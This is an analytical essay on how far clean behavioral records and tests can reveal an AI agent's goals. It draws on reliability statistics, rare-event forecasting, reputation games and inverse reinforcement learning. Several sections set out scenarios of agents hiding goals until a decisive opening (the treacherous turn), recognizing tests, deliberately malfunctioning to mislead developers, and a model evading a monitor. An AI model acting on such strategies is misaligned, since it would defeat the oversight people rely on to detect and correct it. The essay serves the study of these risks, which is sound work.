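Suppose a company uses a software agent to clear old files from its servers. Its makers intended it to free up space without losing anything the company needs, but it may just want to free up as much space as possible. File permissions normally stop it from deleting anything important, so both goals lead it to delete the same files. In about one in a million tasks, someone has set the permissions wrongly, and an agent that only wants to free up space deletes the only copy of the company's customer records. This agent would have deleted the records on its first day if the permissions had allowed it, whereas some agents might deliberately wait for a better opportunity.

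### What a clean record is worth

Assume that an agent with the intended goal never deletes the records, that one with the harmful goal does so with probability $q = 10^{-6}$ per task, and that tasks are independent. A record of $n$ tasks without a loss then multiplies the odds of the harmful goal by

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

For 100,000 clean tasks, this factor is 0.905, so the odds fall by less than a tenth. Reducing them a thousandfold takes about 6.9 million clean tasks. Each clean task supplies about 1.4 millionths of a bit, in the units of the waiting-time formula.

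Ann initially gives the harmful goal a probability of 1%, and Bob gives it 0.01%. Losing the records would cost the company $1 billion, and it would then stop using the agent. The table shows the loss each observer expects over the next million tasks.

| Clean tasks so far | Harmful goal, Ann | Harmful goal, Bob | Expected loss, Ann | Expected loss, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | $6.3 million | $63,000 |
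| 100,000 | 0.91% | 0.009% | $5.7 million | $57,000 |
| 1 million | 0.37% | 0.0037% | $2.3 million | $23,000 |
| 6.9 million | 0.001% | 0.00001% | $6,400 | $63 |

Ann's probability is about a hundred times Bob's in every row. This is because shared evidence doesn't change the ratio of their odds, and probabilities this small are almost equal to odds.

The factor $(1-q)^n$ is also the probability that a harmful agent would have produced the same clean record. If a clean record reduces the odds a thousandfold, a harmful agent would have had a 99.9% chance of spoiling it. The company can therefore get strong reassurance from ordinary use only by running enough tasks that a harmful agent would almost certainly have destroyed the records.

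Ann would learn differently if she could tell when the permissions were wrong. There is a 9.5% chance that this happens at least once in 100,000 tasks, and the agent's behavior on that occasion would settle the question. In the other 90.5% of cases, she would learn nothing.

### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

Ann and Bob know how often a harmful agent would do damage. An observer who doesn't know the rate can use what statisticians call the rule of three. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

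$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tasks with no deletions, the upper limit on the agent's deletion rate is 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no deletions. This limit is thirty times the rate at which the harmful agent deletes the records.

The rule of three needs no prior, but it gives only an upper limit. A Bayesian who wants an estimate can represent her initial beliefs about the rate by a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which work like counts of events and clean trials she has already seen. After $n$ trials that include $r$ events, her estimate is

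$$\frac{a + r}{a + b + n}$$

When $r$ is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. After 100,000 clean tasks, the uniform prior ($a = b = 1$) gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000. The Jeffreys prior ($a = b = 1/2$), another common choice for an observer without information, gives half that. An observer with $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$ would estimate 1 in 10 million.

More clean trials lower all three estimates but leave the ratios between them almost unchanged. Losses bring the estimates together much faster. If the 100,000 tasks had included ten losses, the estimates from $a = 1$ and $a = 0.01$ would differ by only about 10%.

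### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

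They asked what an observer can conclude from testing that produces no failures. If she starts with a prior meant to represent ignorance and sees $t_0$ hours of perfect operation, her probability that the software will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

She therefore gives it even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, she would first have to watch it last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

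An observer with a stronger prior needs a shorter test, but most of her final confidence then comes from the prior. In one example, an observer sees a program run for a thousand hours and gives it even odds of reaching a million. She had already put that probability at 46% before the test. A test can raise confidence more if the observer thought the program might well fail it. Within the same family of priors, someone who gave the program only a 50% chance of surviving the first thousand hours could go from 25% to 50%, but she would still have learned little about the next 999,000 hours.

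*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reaches a similar conclusion without using priors. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered extrapolating from how a program improves as testers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

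Self-driving cars raise the same question. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

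Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to the small fleet. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days of the year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By the same arithmetic, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. A larger fleet shortens the wait, but the same number of miles must be driven, and each one exposes people to the risk. Simulation avoids this exposure, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, warn that long simulated tests shift the doubt to other questions, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct.

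### Reasoning from part of a prior

If conclusions from a clean record depend so much on the prior, the prior should include only what the observer can defend. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a failure rate is below some target, but none for choosing a particular probability distribution over all possible rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, she specifies only the belief she can defend and draws the least favorable conclusion that follows from any prior consistent with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an early version of this method.

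Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Suppose an observer has confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is no higher than a design target $\epsilon$, and wants confidence $c$ that it is below some higher rate $p$. After a clean record, the least favorable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly on the target and the rest just above $p$. For small rates, the number of miles required is then approximately

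$$n = \frac{1}{p - \epsilon} \ln\left(\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the fatality rate of human drivers and the target, $\epsilon$, to one hundredth of that rate. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. An observer who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two. By this formula, an observer who was already 95% sure that the car meets the target would need no test miles.

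A safe record in one place may be surprisingly weak evidence of safety in another. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the company moves it to a second. If the observer is 99% sure that the car will be no more dangerous there, she needs about 19 million more clean miles. If she is 80% sure, she needs about 170 million, which is more than she needed in the first city. Her strong belief about the design target applied to the first city, and for the second she has only the weaker belief that the car will be no more dangerous. Beyond a certain point, further clean driving in the first city increases the number of miles she needs in the second, because it suggests that the first city may have been exceptionally safe.

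*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that a system will complete its next $m$ tasks without failing. Suppose Ann is 99% sure that the file-clearing agent would never delete the records, but takes no position on how often it would do so otherwise. The paper's result for clean records implies that, for her, the chance of a loss in the next $k$ tasks after $k$ clean ones could be as high as 0.25%. This limit is the same whether $k$ is a thousand or a billion. In the worst case, a harmful agent deletes records just rarely enough to have about an even chance of completing the first $k$ tasks without a loss, and a longer record only lowers that worst-case rate of deletion. If the company plans a thousand times as many tasks as it has observed, the limit rises to 0.99%,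 which is almost all of Ann's original 1% doubt. Bob's limits are a hundredth of hers in both cases.

Two observers who use the method and start from the same partial belief will therefore reach the same conclusion, which removes disagreements about the shape of the prior. But the method does not reconcile Ann's 99% with Bob's 99.99%. The conclusion is also conservative only for the claim in question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one claim can give dangerously optimistic answers about another. Salako and Muhammad add that even small departures from the assumption of independent failures can have a large effect.

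### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

All these calculations count each task simply as a success or a failure. Language models can provide more information, because an experimenter can measure how probable a harmful response was even when the model didn't produce it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that their tests were too small to reveal. For each query they measured the probability $p$ that the model would respond in a specified harmful way, and converted it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They assumed that among the highest scores, the fraction $S$ of queries that exceed a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

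$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest score in a larger set. In one set of experiments, they used 900 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that bear more directly on goals. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the harmful answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The error was 0.14 on the questions that matter most in practice, where no instructions in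 the small test had made the harmful answer the more probable one. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how a model's responses to the same query vary. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

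Running so many repetitions takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common. They weighted each response by how much more or less probable it was under the original model. This technique, importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

A tester could use importance sampling to find out how often the file-clearing agent would delete the records when the permissions are wrong, but only if she thought to test that case. The wording of the test would matter too, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

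Extrapolation doesn't require the tester to think of the dangerous situation, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two assumptions it relies on. The line must stay nearly straight well beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores in use. The paper gives the example of a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none that cause a failure, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

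They applied the forecasting method to real prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested. They point out that if little can be learned about a model's scores on rare inputs from its scores on common ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. They therefore trained models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

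The file-clearing agent violates the second assumption. If the permissions are correct in every test, all the scores come from tasks where the two goals lead to the same act. Extending the line to tasks with the wrong permissions would depend on a prior belief that the agent behaves similarly there, and Ann and Bob could disagree about that as easily as about the goal. The forecasts also concern the agent's behavior, not its cause. An agent with the intended goal might occasionally delete the records by mistake, and the company's expected loss is the same whether a goal or an error causes the deletion.

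### Whether small gaps in probability matter

Ann and Bob arguably disagree very little. Their probabilities for the harmful goal start less than one percentage point apart, and the distance $d_n$ between their forecasts also starts below one percentage point. By the standard of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, their forecasts have almost merged before the agent does anything.

But $d_n$ measures differences in probability, and a decision also depends on what is at stake. If a loss can be anything from zero to $L$, the observers' expected losses satisfy

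$$\left| E_{\text{Ann}}[\text{loss}] - E_{\text{Bob}}[\text{loss}] \right| \le L\, d_n$$

For any fixed $L$, the right side goes to zero, so the theorem ensures that the observers agree about expected losses in the long run. But after 100,000 clean tasks, $d_n$ is still about 0.009, so with $1 billion at stake, their expected losses could differ by up to about $9 million.

Suppose a $500,000 backup would protect the company for the next million tasks. After 100,000 clean tasks, Ann would buy it because she expects to lose $5.7 million without it, but Bob would not, because he expects to lose $57,000. If losing the records cost less than about $87 million, neither would buy the backup, and the reply would be correct. If it cost more than about $8.7 billion, both would buy it, so very high stakes can bring them back into agreement about a cheap precaution. They would still disagree about a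 more expensive one, such as not using the agent at all.

The number of tasks matters as much as the size of each loss. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. Heavy use also provides evidence quickly. If copies of the file-clearing agent did a billion tasks a day across many companies, they would complete 6.9 million in about ten minutes, and a clean record would leave Ann and Bob with little to disagree about. But if the agent had the harmful goal, the first company would lose its records after about a minute and a half on average. This may be an acceptable way to settle the disagreement if such a loss is recoverable. Otherwise, the companies have to decide whether to use the agent while Ann's and Bob's estimates are still a hundredfold apart.

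## Agents that act alike under several goals until a decisive moment

The harmful version of the file-clearing agent deleted the customer records whenever the permissions allowed. A more calculating agent might leave them alone even then, because the company would notice the loss and shut the agent down before it had a larger opportunity. Until that opportunity came, its good conduct would serve a hidden goal as well as the intended one.

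### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen with an advanced AI system. In Bostrom's scenario, driverless trucks and military drones cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then build a more general system and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. It cooperates and shows good judgment, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. They let it out, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The system cooperates while it is weak, then begins without warning to pursue its own values directly once it is strong enough.

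*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, explains why an agent's best strategy changes once it becomes powerful enough. A weak agent gets more by trading and cooperating with others than by fighting them, and it has reason to seem friendly to operators who can shut it down. Neither reason applies once the agent can take what it wants and resist being shut down.

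Bostrom's argument can be read as a claim about likelihoods. Let $h$ be a hidden goal, $g$ the intended goal and $W$ a record of good conduct while the system is weak. The claim is that

$$\frac{P(W \mid h)}{P(W \mid g)} \approx 1$$

The record then doesn't change the odds between the two goals, as with any two goals in the same equivalence class. The trend toward safer behavior doesn't change them either, because both goals predict it. An agent with the intended goal makes fewer mistakes as it gets smarter, and an agent with a hidden goal gets better at working out what will satisfy its makers. Because the likelihood ratio is 1, good conduct is also no evidence *for* a hidden goal.

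The agent need not be hiding anything. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal throughout is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it can only do this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it realizes that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Even a system's failure can mislead observers. A system might expect that if its makers scrap it, they will build a successor with a similar goal. It could then deliberately malfunction in a way that leads them to a reassuring but false diagnosis, so that they trust the successor more.

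### What a clean step is worth

How much a clean record counts depends on when an agent with a hidden goal would show it. Let $T$ be the step at which it would first do so, and suppose that an agent with the intended goal never misbehaves. After $n$ clean steps,

$$\frac{P(h \mid n \text{ clean steps})}{P(g \mid n \text{ clean steps})} = \frac{P(h)}{P(g)} \times P(T > n \mid h)$$

The odds on the hidden goal shrink only by the probability that it would not yet have shown itself.

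Ann thinks an agent with a hidden goal would reveal it with probability 0.001 at each step, perhaps by misjudging what it can do undetected. After 5,000 steps with no such slip, the last factor is $0.999^{5000}$, so her odds that the agent has a hidden goal have fallen to 0.7% of their starting value. Bob thinks the agent would wait for an opportunity it could recognize, such as control of the company's backups as well as its records. No such opportunity has come, so for him the factor is 1 and his odds haven't changed.

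The table gives the probability that each of three observers assigns to a hidden goal, starting from 1%. The third is undecided about timing. She thinks an agent with a hidden goal has a 10% chance of being as patient as Bob believes and a 90% chance of being as careless as Ann believes.

| Clean steps | Ann | Bob | Undecided observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1% | 0.43% |
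| 5,000 | 0.007% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005% | 1% | 0.10% |

Ann and Bob start with the same prior but make different assumptions about how the agent plans, so the same evidence drives them apart. After 5,000 steps, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 150. Their forecasts for the next ordinary step are almost identical, but they expect different behavior if the agent gets an opportunity.

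The undecided observer's odds that the agent has a hidden goal can never fall below a tenth of their starting value, because a clean record is evidence against careless agents but not against patient ones, which behave well until they have an opening. After 5,000 steps, she is 94% sure that if the agent has a hidden goal, it is waiting for an opening.

Ann's calculation also requires the chance of a slip to stay the same. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behavior. Suppose the agent learns to hide its goal better, so that the chance of a slip starts at 0.001 and halves every 1,000 steps. Over an endless record, these chances add up to only 2, and the odds never fall below $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of their starting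 value. The odds go to zero only if the chances add up to infinity.

Bob's odds that the agent has a hidden goal would fall quickly if the agent had an opening to act on that goal and let it pass. If he thinks an agent with a hidden goal would take such an opening nine times in ten, one refusal cuts his odds to a tenth of what they were. Ann needs about 2,300 clean steps for the same reduction. But Bob would have to be confident that the agent recognized the opening and wasn't waiting for a better one.

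Well-meaning agents also make mistakes, so a clean record can raise the odds of a hidden goal instead of lowering them. Suppose an agent with the intended goal makes a visible mistake at one step in 1,000, while an agent with a hidden goal is more careful and makes one in 2,000. Then 5,000 steps without a visible mistake multiply the odds of the hidden goal by about twelve.

### Imitation in repeated games

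Economists have worked out when a self-interested player gains by imitating a committed one. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has a monopoly in several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to enter the market. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which costs them both money.

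In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival will enter. A price war in the next-to-last town would therefore not keep the last rival out, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In Selten's analysis every rival enters and the store never fights.

Kreps and Wilson assumed that the rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. This gives a "weak" store, which loses by fighting, a reason to fight anyway, because sharing the market even once would prove it weak and bring in every later rival.

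Suppose a rival gains ½ if the store shares the market and loses ½ in a price war. With $n$ towns left, a rival stays out if it puts the probability that the store is strong above $(1/2)^n$. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, every rival stays out as long as more than ten towns remain, because even a weak store would certainly fight. Halving the initial probability adds only about one more town in which a weak store might reveal that it is weak.

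Near the end, the weak store begins to fight only some of the time. If the rivals initially believe the store is strong with probability 1/10, the first rival to enter does so with three towns left, and a weak store fights with probability 1/3. If the store fights, the probability that it is strong rises to 1/4. The rivals would have learned nothing from a fight in the early towns, because both kinds of store would have fought.

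Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with rivals who have a different doubt. These rivals slightly suspect that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. However small this suspicion is, the chance that the store's reputation keeps rivals out stays above some fixed level. They also found that a reputation is worth more when the store expects to use it for longer. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied the idea to trust. People become credible by acting reliably, and in some situations they can then gain by exploiting that credibility.

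If the strong store stands for an agent with the intended goal and the weak store for one with a hidden goal, these models support Bob's view of a clean record. One important difference is that the rivals know how many towns remain, so they know when to expect the imitation to end, while Bob may not know when the agent will have a chance to act on a hidden goal.

### Why such reputations fade, and when they need not

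A later result favors Ann. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) consider a player who faces an endless series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and sees only noisy signals of what she has done. She is either committed to one way of acting or "normal", meaning she does whatever is best for her. They prove that if she is normal, then in any equilibrium the probability her opponents assign to her being committed goes to zero with probability 1.

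The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the others stayed uncertain about her type forever. They would eventually detect any lasting difference between the two types from the signals, so they would have to expect both to act alike, and would treat her as they would treat the committed type. Their opinion would also have settled, so one more bad signal would hardly change it. She could then gain by cheating a little, with almost no effect on how they treat her. Many small acts of cheating would produce a visible difference between the types, which contradicts the assumption that the others stay uncertain.

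The difference may take a long time to become visible. Suppose careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 80%. An agent that is careless on one job in ten succeeds 89% of the time. Each job gives the observer about 0.0008 bits of evidence on average, so she needs about 13,000 jobs to gain 10 bits.

The theorem needs several conditions, and an agent that waits to commit one irreversible act violates most of them.

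| Condition | Agent that gains by cheating a little on every job | Agent that waits for one irreversible act |
|---|---|---|
| The rounds never end and all offer the same choices | Roughly true | False: the opening is unlike earlier rounds, and there may be no rounds after it |
| Any signal can follow any act | True: a bad result may be bad luck | False: nobody could mistake the act for bad luck |
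| The frequency of signals eventually reveals how the agent acts | True | True of ordinary jobs, but not of what it would do at the opening |
| The agent would gain by departing from good conduct in an ordinary round | True | False: good conduct is its best policy until the opening |

The last condition matters most. The proof works because the normal player can't resist small gains, so an agent that wants nothing it could get by cheating on an ordinary job can keep its reputation indefinitely.

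Clear signals would not solve the problem. Cripps and colleagues point out that reputations can be permanent when everyone sees exactly what the player does, because a single departure reveals her type and brings punishment. The threat of punishment keeps her behaving well, but it fails if an agent's irreversible act would leave nobody able to punish it.

Even where the theorem applies, it puts no limit on how long a reputation can last. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient player can profit from a reputation however small the initial probability that she is committed. In the main example that Cripps and colleagues discuss, such a player begins every equilibrium by imitating the committed type almost perfectly for a long time. They suggest that a reputation could last indefinitely if the player's type could change over time, because the others would always have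 some reason to doubt what type she is.

### Agents that recognize a test

An observer could try to stage the decisive moment and watch what the agent does. This works only if the agent can't tell that the moment is staged.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that behavioral tests alone cannot distinguish between certain hypotheses about an agent, given three assumptions. The tester sees the agent's behavior in only finitely many situations. Her hypotheses include agents whose behavior can depend on signs that they are being tested. And at least two of her hypotheses, the ones the tests cannot distinguish, imply the same behavior in every tested situation but different behavior elsewhere.

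This is the frozen-odds argument applied to tests, so it depends mostly on the third assumption, that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. If the tester could severely restrict her hypotheses, for instance to agents that can't represent context at all, she might identify the right one. He also denies that good behavior implies deception or that tests are useless.

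A simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent must cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. The other's goal is to take as few steps as possible, and it follows the safe path only when it sees guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

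The second agent could behave so differently because the guardrails told it where it was. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on this effect. Let $R$ be the setting, either a test or real use with equal probability, and let $Z$ be what the agent sees. The agent's acts can depend on the setting only through what it sees, so they can't carry more information about the setting than $Z$ does. It follows that

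$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference, over all kinds of act, between the probability of an act in tests and its probability in real use. $I(Z;R)$, the mutual information in nats, measures how much the agent's observations reveal about the setting. If they reveal 0.02 nats, the difference can be at most 0.2. In the lava example, the guardrails reveal about 0.22 nats, which allows a difference of up to 0.66. The actual difference was 0.48.

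An agent that can guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is in a test or in real use has about 0.02 nats of information about its setting. If it misbehaves whenever it guesses that it is in real use, it misbehaves in 60% of real tasks and 40% of tests. This difference of 0.2 is the largest that 0.02 nats allows, but the tester would catch the agent almost immediately. An agent with the same amount of information that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in at most about 6% of real tasks.

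The bound offers much less protection against a single decisive act. Suppose one real task in a million presents an opening that no test could imitate. On average, the agent then learns only about 0.00000035 nats about its setting, because it almost always learns nothing. The bound limits the difference between its behavior in tests and in real tasks to less than 0.1%, but the agent can still behave perfectly in every test and act when the opening comes.

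Researchers have found that current language models sometimes respond to signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro cites work in which models behaved differently when they were being assessed, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind report early signs of an ability to scheme, which modern training methods have not eliminated. These findings make Bob's view of a clean record harder to dismiss, but they don't establish that the models have hidden goals. Santos-Grueiro notes that a model may simply be fragile, relying on features that happen to be common in tests, and that this looks the same as strategy within the tests.

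Smith and colleagues explain the distinction with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it understood its owner's beliefs, it would presumably give up once the owner was clearly skeptical. An agent with only a reflex will respond whenever its cue appears, even when it gains nothing, so it will tend to reveal itself, as Ann expects. But an agent that reasons about what its observers believe can wait, as Bob expects.

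### Where a low prior could come from

A critic of Bostrom's argument can reply that observers should have given a hidden goal very low odds from the start. An observer who gives it a probability of one in a billion can reasonably remain unworried if she has grounds for that figure.

She might appeal to simplicity, since "behave well in tests and do something else otherwise" seems to need a longer description than "behave well". Santos-Grueiro answers that ordinary training with about 1,500 examples was enough to make a small language model switch its behavior in this way. But he trained the model to switch, so the experiment shows that the prior shouldn't be zero, but it doesn't show how often training for good conduct produces a switch by accident. The switch was also crude, since the model gave the intended response only 16% of the time when he reworded the signs of testing and of real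 use.

The appeal to simplicity is also weak because a competent agent doesn't need a separate rule for waiting. Waiting follows from its goal and its understanding of its situation. We should therefore compare the lengths of the two goals, and which one is shorter depends on the reference language.

Knowing how an agent was trained gives firmer support for a low prior. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications for a biased decision process. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model described applicants of certain nationalities in more critical language. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit. Because the training task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues would expect a habit, though they say only further investigation could settle it. This reasoning supports a low prior less strongly when a model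 has trained on a wide range of tasks and knows a good deal about its own situation.

An observer could also have a low prior because detection keeps imitators rare. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) studies people who pretend to belong to another social group, and finds that if detection is moderately accurate, there may be few imitators even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide. But those people choose whether to pretend, while an AI model doesn't choose the goal that training gives it. Detection would make hidden goals rarer only if developers discarded or retrained the models they caught, and models that waited for a decisive moment would be the least likely to be caught. The paper also models detection efforts as depending on how much mimicry there is, so testers who relaxed because they expected few imitators could end up with more.

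Finally, an observer could look at earlier, weaker systems that came from similar training and were too clumsy to hide a goal for long. If developers had built 300 of them and none had shown a hidden goal, then by the rule of three she could be 95% confident that such training produces hidden goals less than 1% of the time. To lower that bound to one in a million, she would need about three million independent systems. Even then, the evidence would not rule out a goal like making the sponsor happy, because a weak system with that goal behaves well without hiding anything.

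## Agents that are still learning or whose goals change

So far Ann and Bob have watched agents whose goal and skill stay the same, but real agents often change while they are being watched. A learner keeps its goal and gets better at pursuing it. An agent with a drifting goal pursues different things at different times, though its skill may not change. Either can look like an agent that was waiting for an opportunity and changed its behavior when the opportunity came, with the same goal and skill as before.

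### Early mistakes read as preferences

Suppose the mouse wants the corner but starts with a bad habit that sends it toward the cheese at 70% of the first 50 forks. It then partly unlearns the habit and takes each branch half the time for the next 50. Over the 100 forks, it turns toward the cheese 60 times and toward the corner 40 times. Ann and Bob still assume that it takes the branch toward its goal nine times in ten, so they count the 20 extra turns toward the cheese as 63 bits of evidence that it wants the cheese. Bob started 10 bits in favor of the corner, but he now favors the cheese by 53 bits and is almost certain of the wrong goal.

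A third observer expects the mouse to learn. She thinks a mouse with this habit would reach 90% cheese turns by the second half if it wanted the cheese, and would fall to 50% if it wanted the corner. The first 50 forks give her no evidence either way, because she expects the same habit under both goals. The second 50 give her about 37 bits of evidence for the corner. She reaches the opposite conclusion from Bob, who has seen the same turns, because she treats the direction of change as evidence.

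If the mouse eventually becomes as competent as Ann and Bob assume, they will recover. At 2.54 bits per fork, about 25 more forks would cancel the 63 bits. A learning period that ends can mislead them by only a finite amount, so it delays agreement on the true goal without preventing it. The mistake is more serious if they have to decide before the mouse finishes learning.

### Improvement as evidence

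Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced this problem in *Learning from a Learner* with a story about a visitor to Japan who watches a friend learn a board game from her grandfather. The visitor doesn't speak Japanese, and nobody can explain the rules to him. Jacq and colleagues ask whether he could work out the aim of the game from his friend's progress and then beat both players.

Their answer depends on an assumption about how she improves. They assume that the learner moves from an old policy $\pi_1$ to a new policy $\pi_2$ by the rule

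$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\tau}$$

Here $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes act $a$ in state $s$ and then goes on following its old policy, including a bonus for randomness. The number $\tau$ sets the size of that bonus. An observer who knows both policies, $\tau$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and where each act leads can calculate a reward function that explains the change:

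$$\bar r(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \tau\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, D\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

The first term is higher for acts that the new policy favors. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, to correct for how much the policy changed in the states the act leads to. Jacq and colleagues prove that $\bar r$ differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. Complete knowledge of an expert who has finished learning leaves the same ambiguity, so two snapshots of a learner that still performs poorly can be just as informative. More snapshots from the same environment cannot remove the ambiguity, because rewards that differ only by shaping produce the same improvements.

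In a small grid world, a learner that moved at random scored −19.7, and after one improvement it scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward that Jacq and colleagues recovered from those two policies scored 5.68, the highest possible. Jacq and colleagues then tested observers who saw only 1,000 sampled moves per improvement and always assumed the rule above, whatever method the learner used. The observers also set $\tau$ to 0.7 when its true value was 0.3.

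| Learner's method | Improvements observed | Learner's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed rule | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps between a uniform and an optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method therefore tolerated some errors about the learner. It also did well on three of four simulated robots, where the observers scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on a scale that set the learner's first observed policy at 0 and its last at 1. On the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99, worse than the learner at the start. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the hopper fell over so often early in training that lying on the ground looked rewarding to the observer. If so, the observer mistook the learner's errors for preferences.

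Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people and many learning algorithms don't improve steadily. They assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would raise its expected reward fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, \omega)$$

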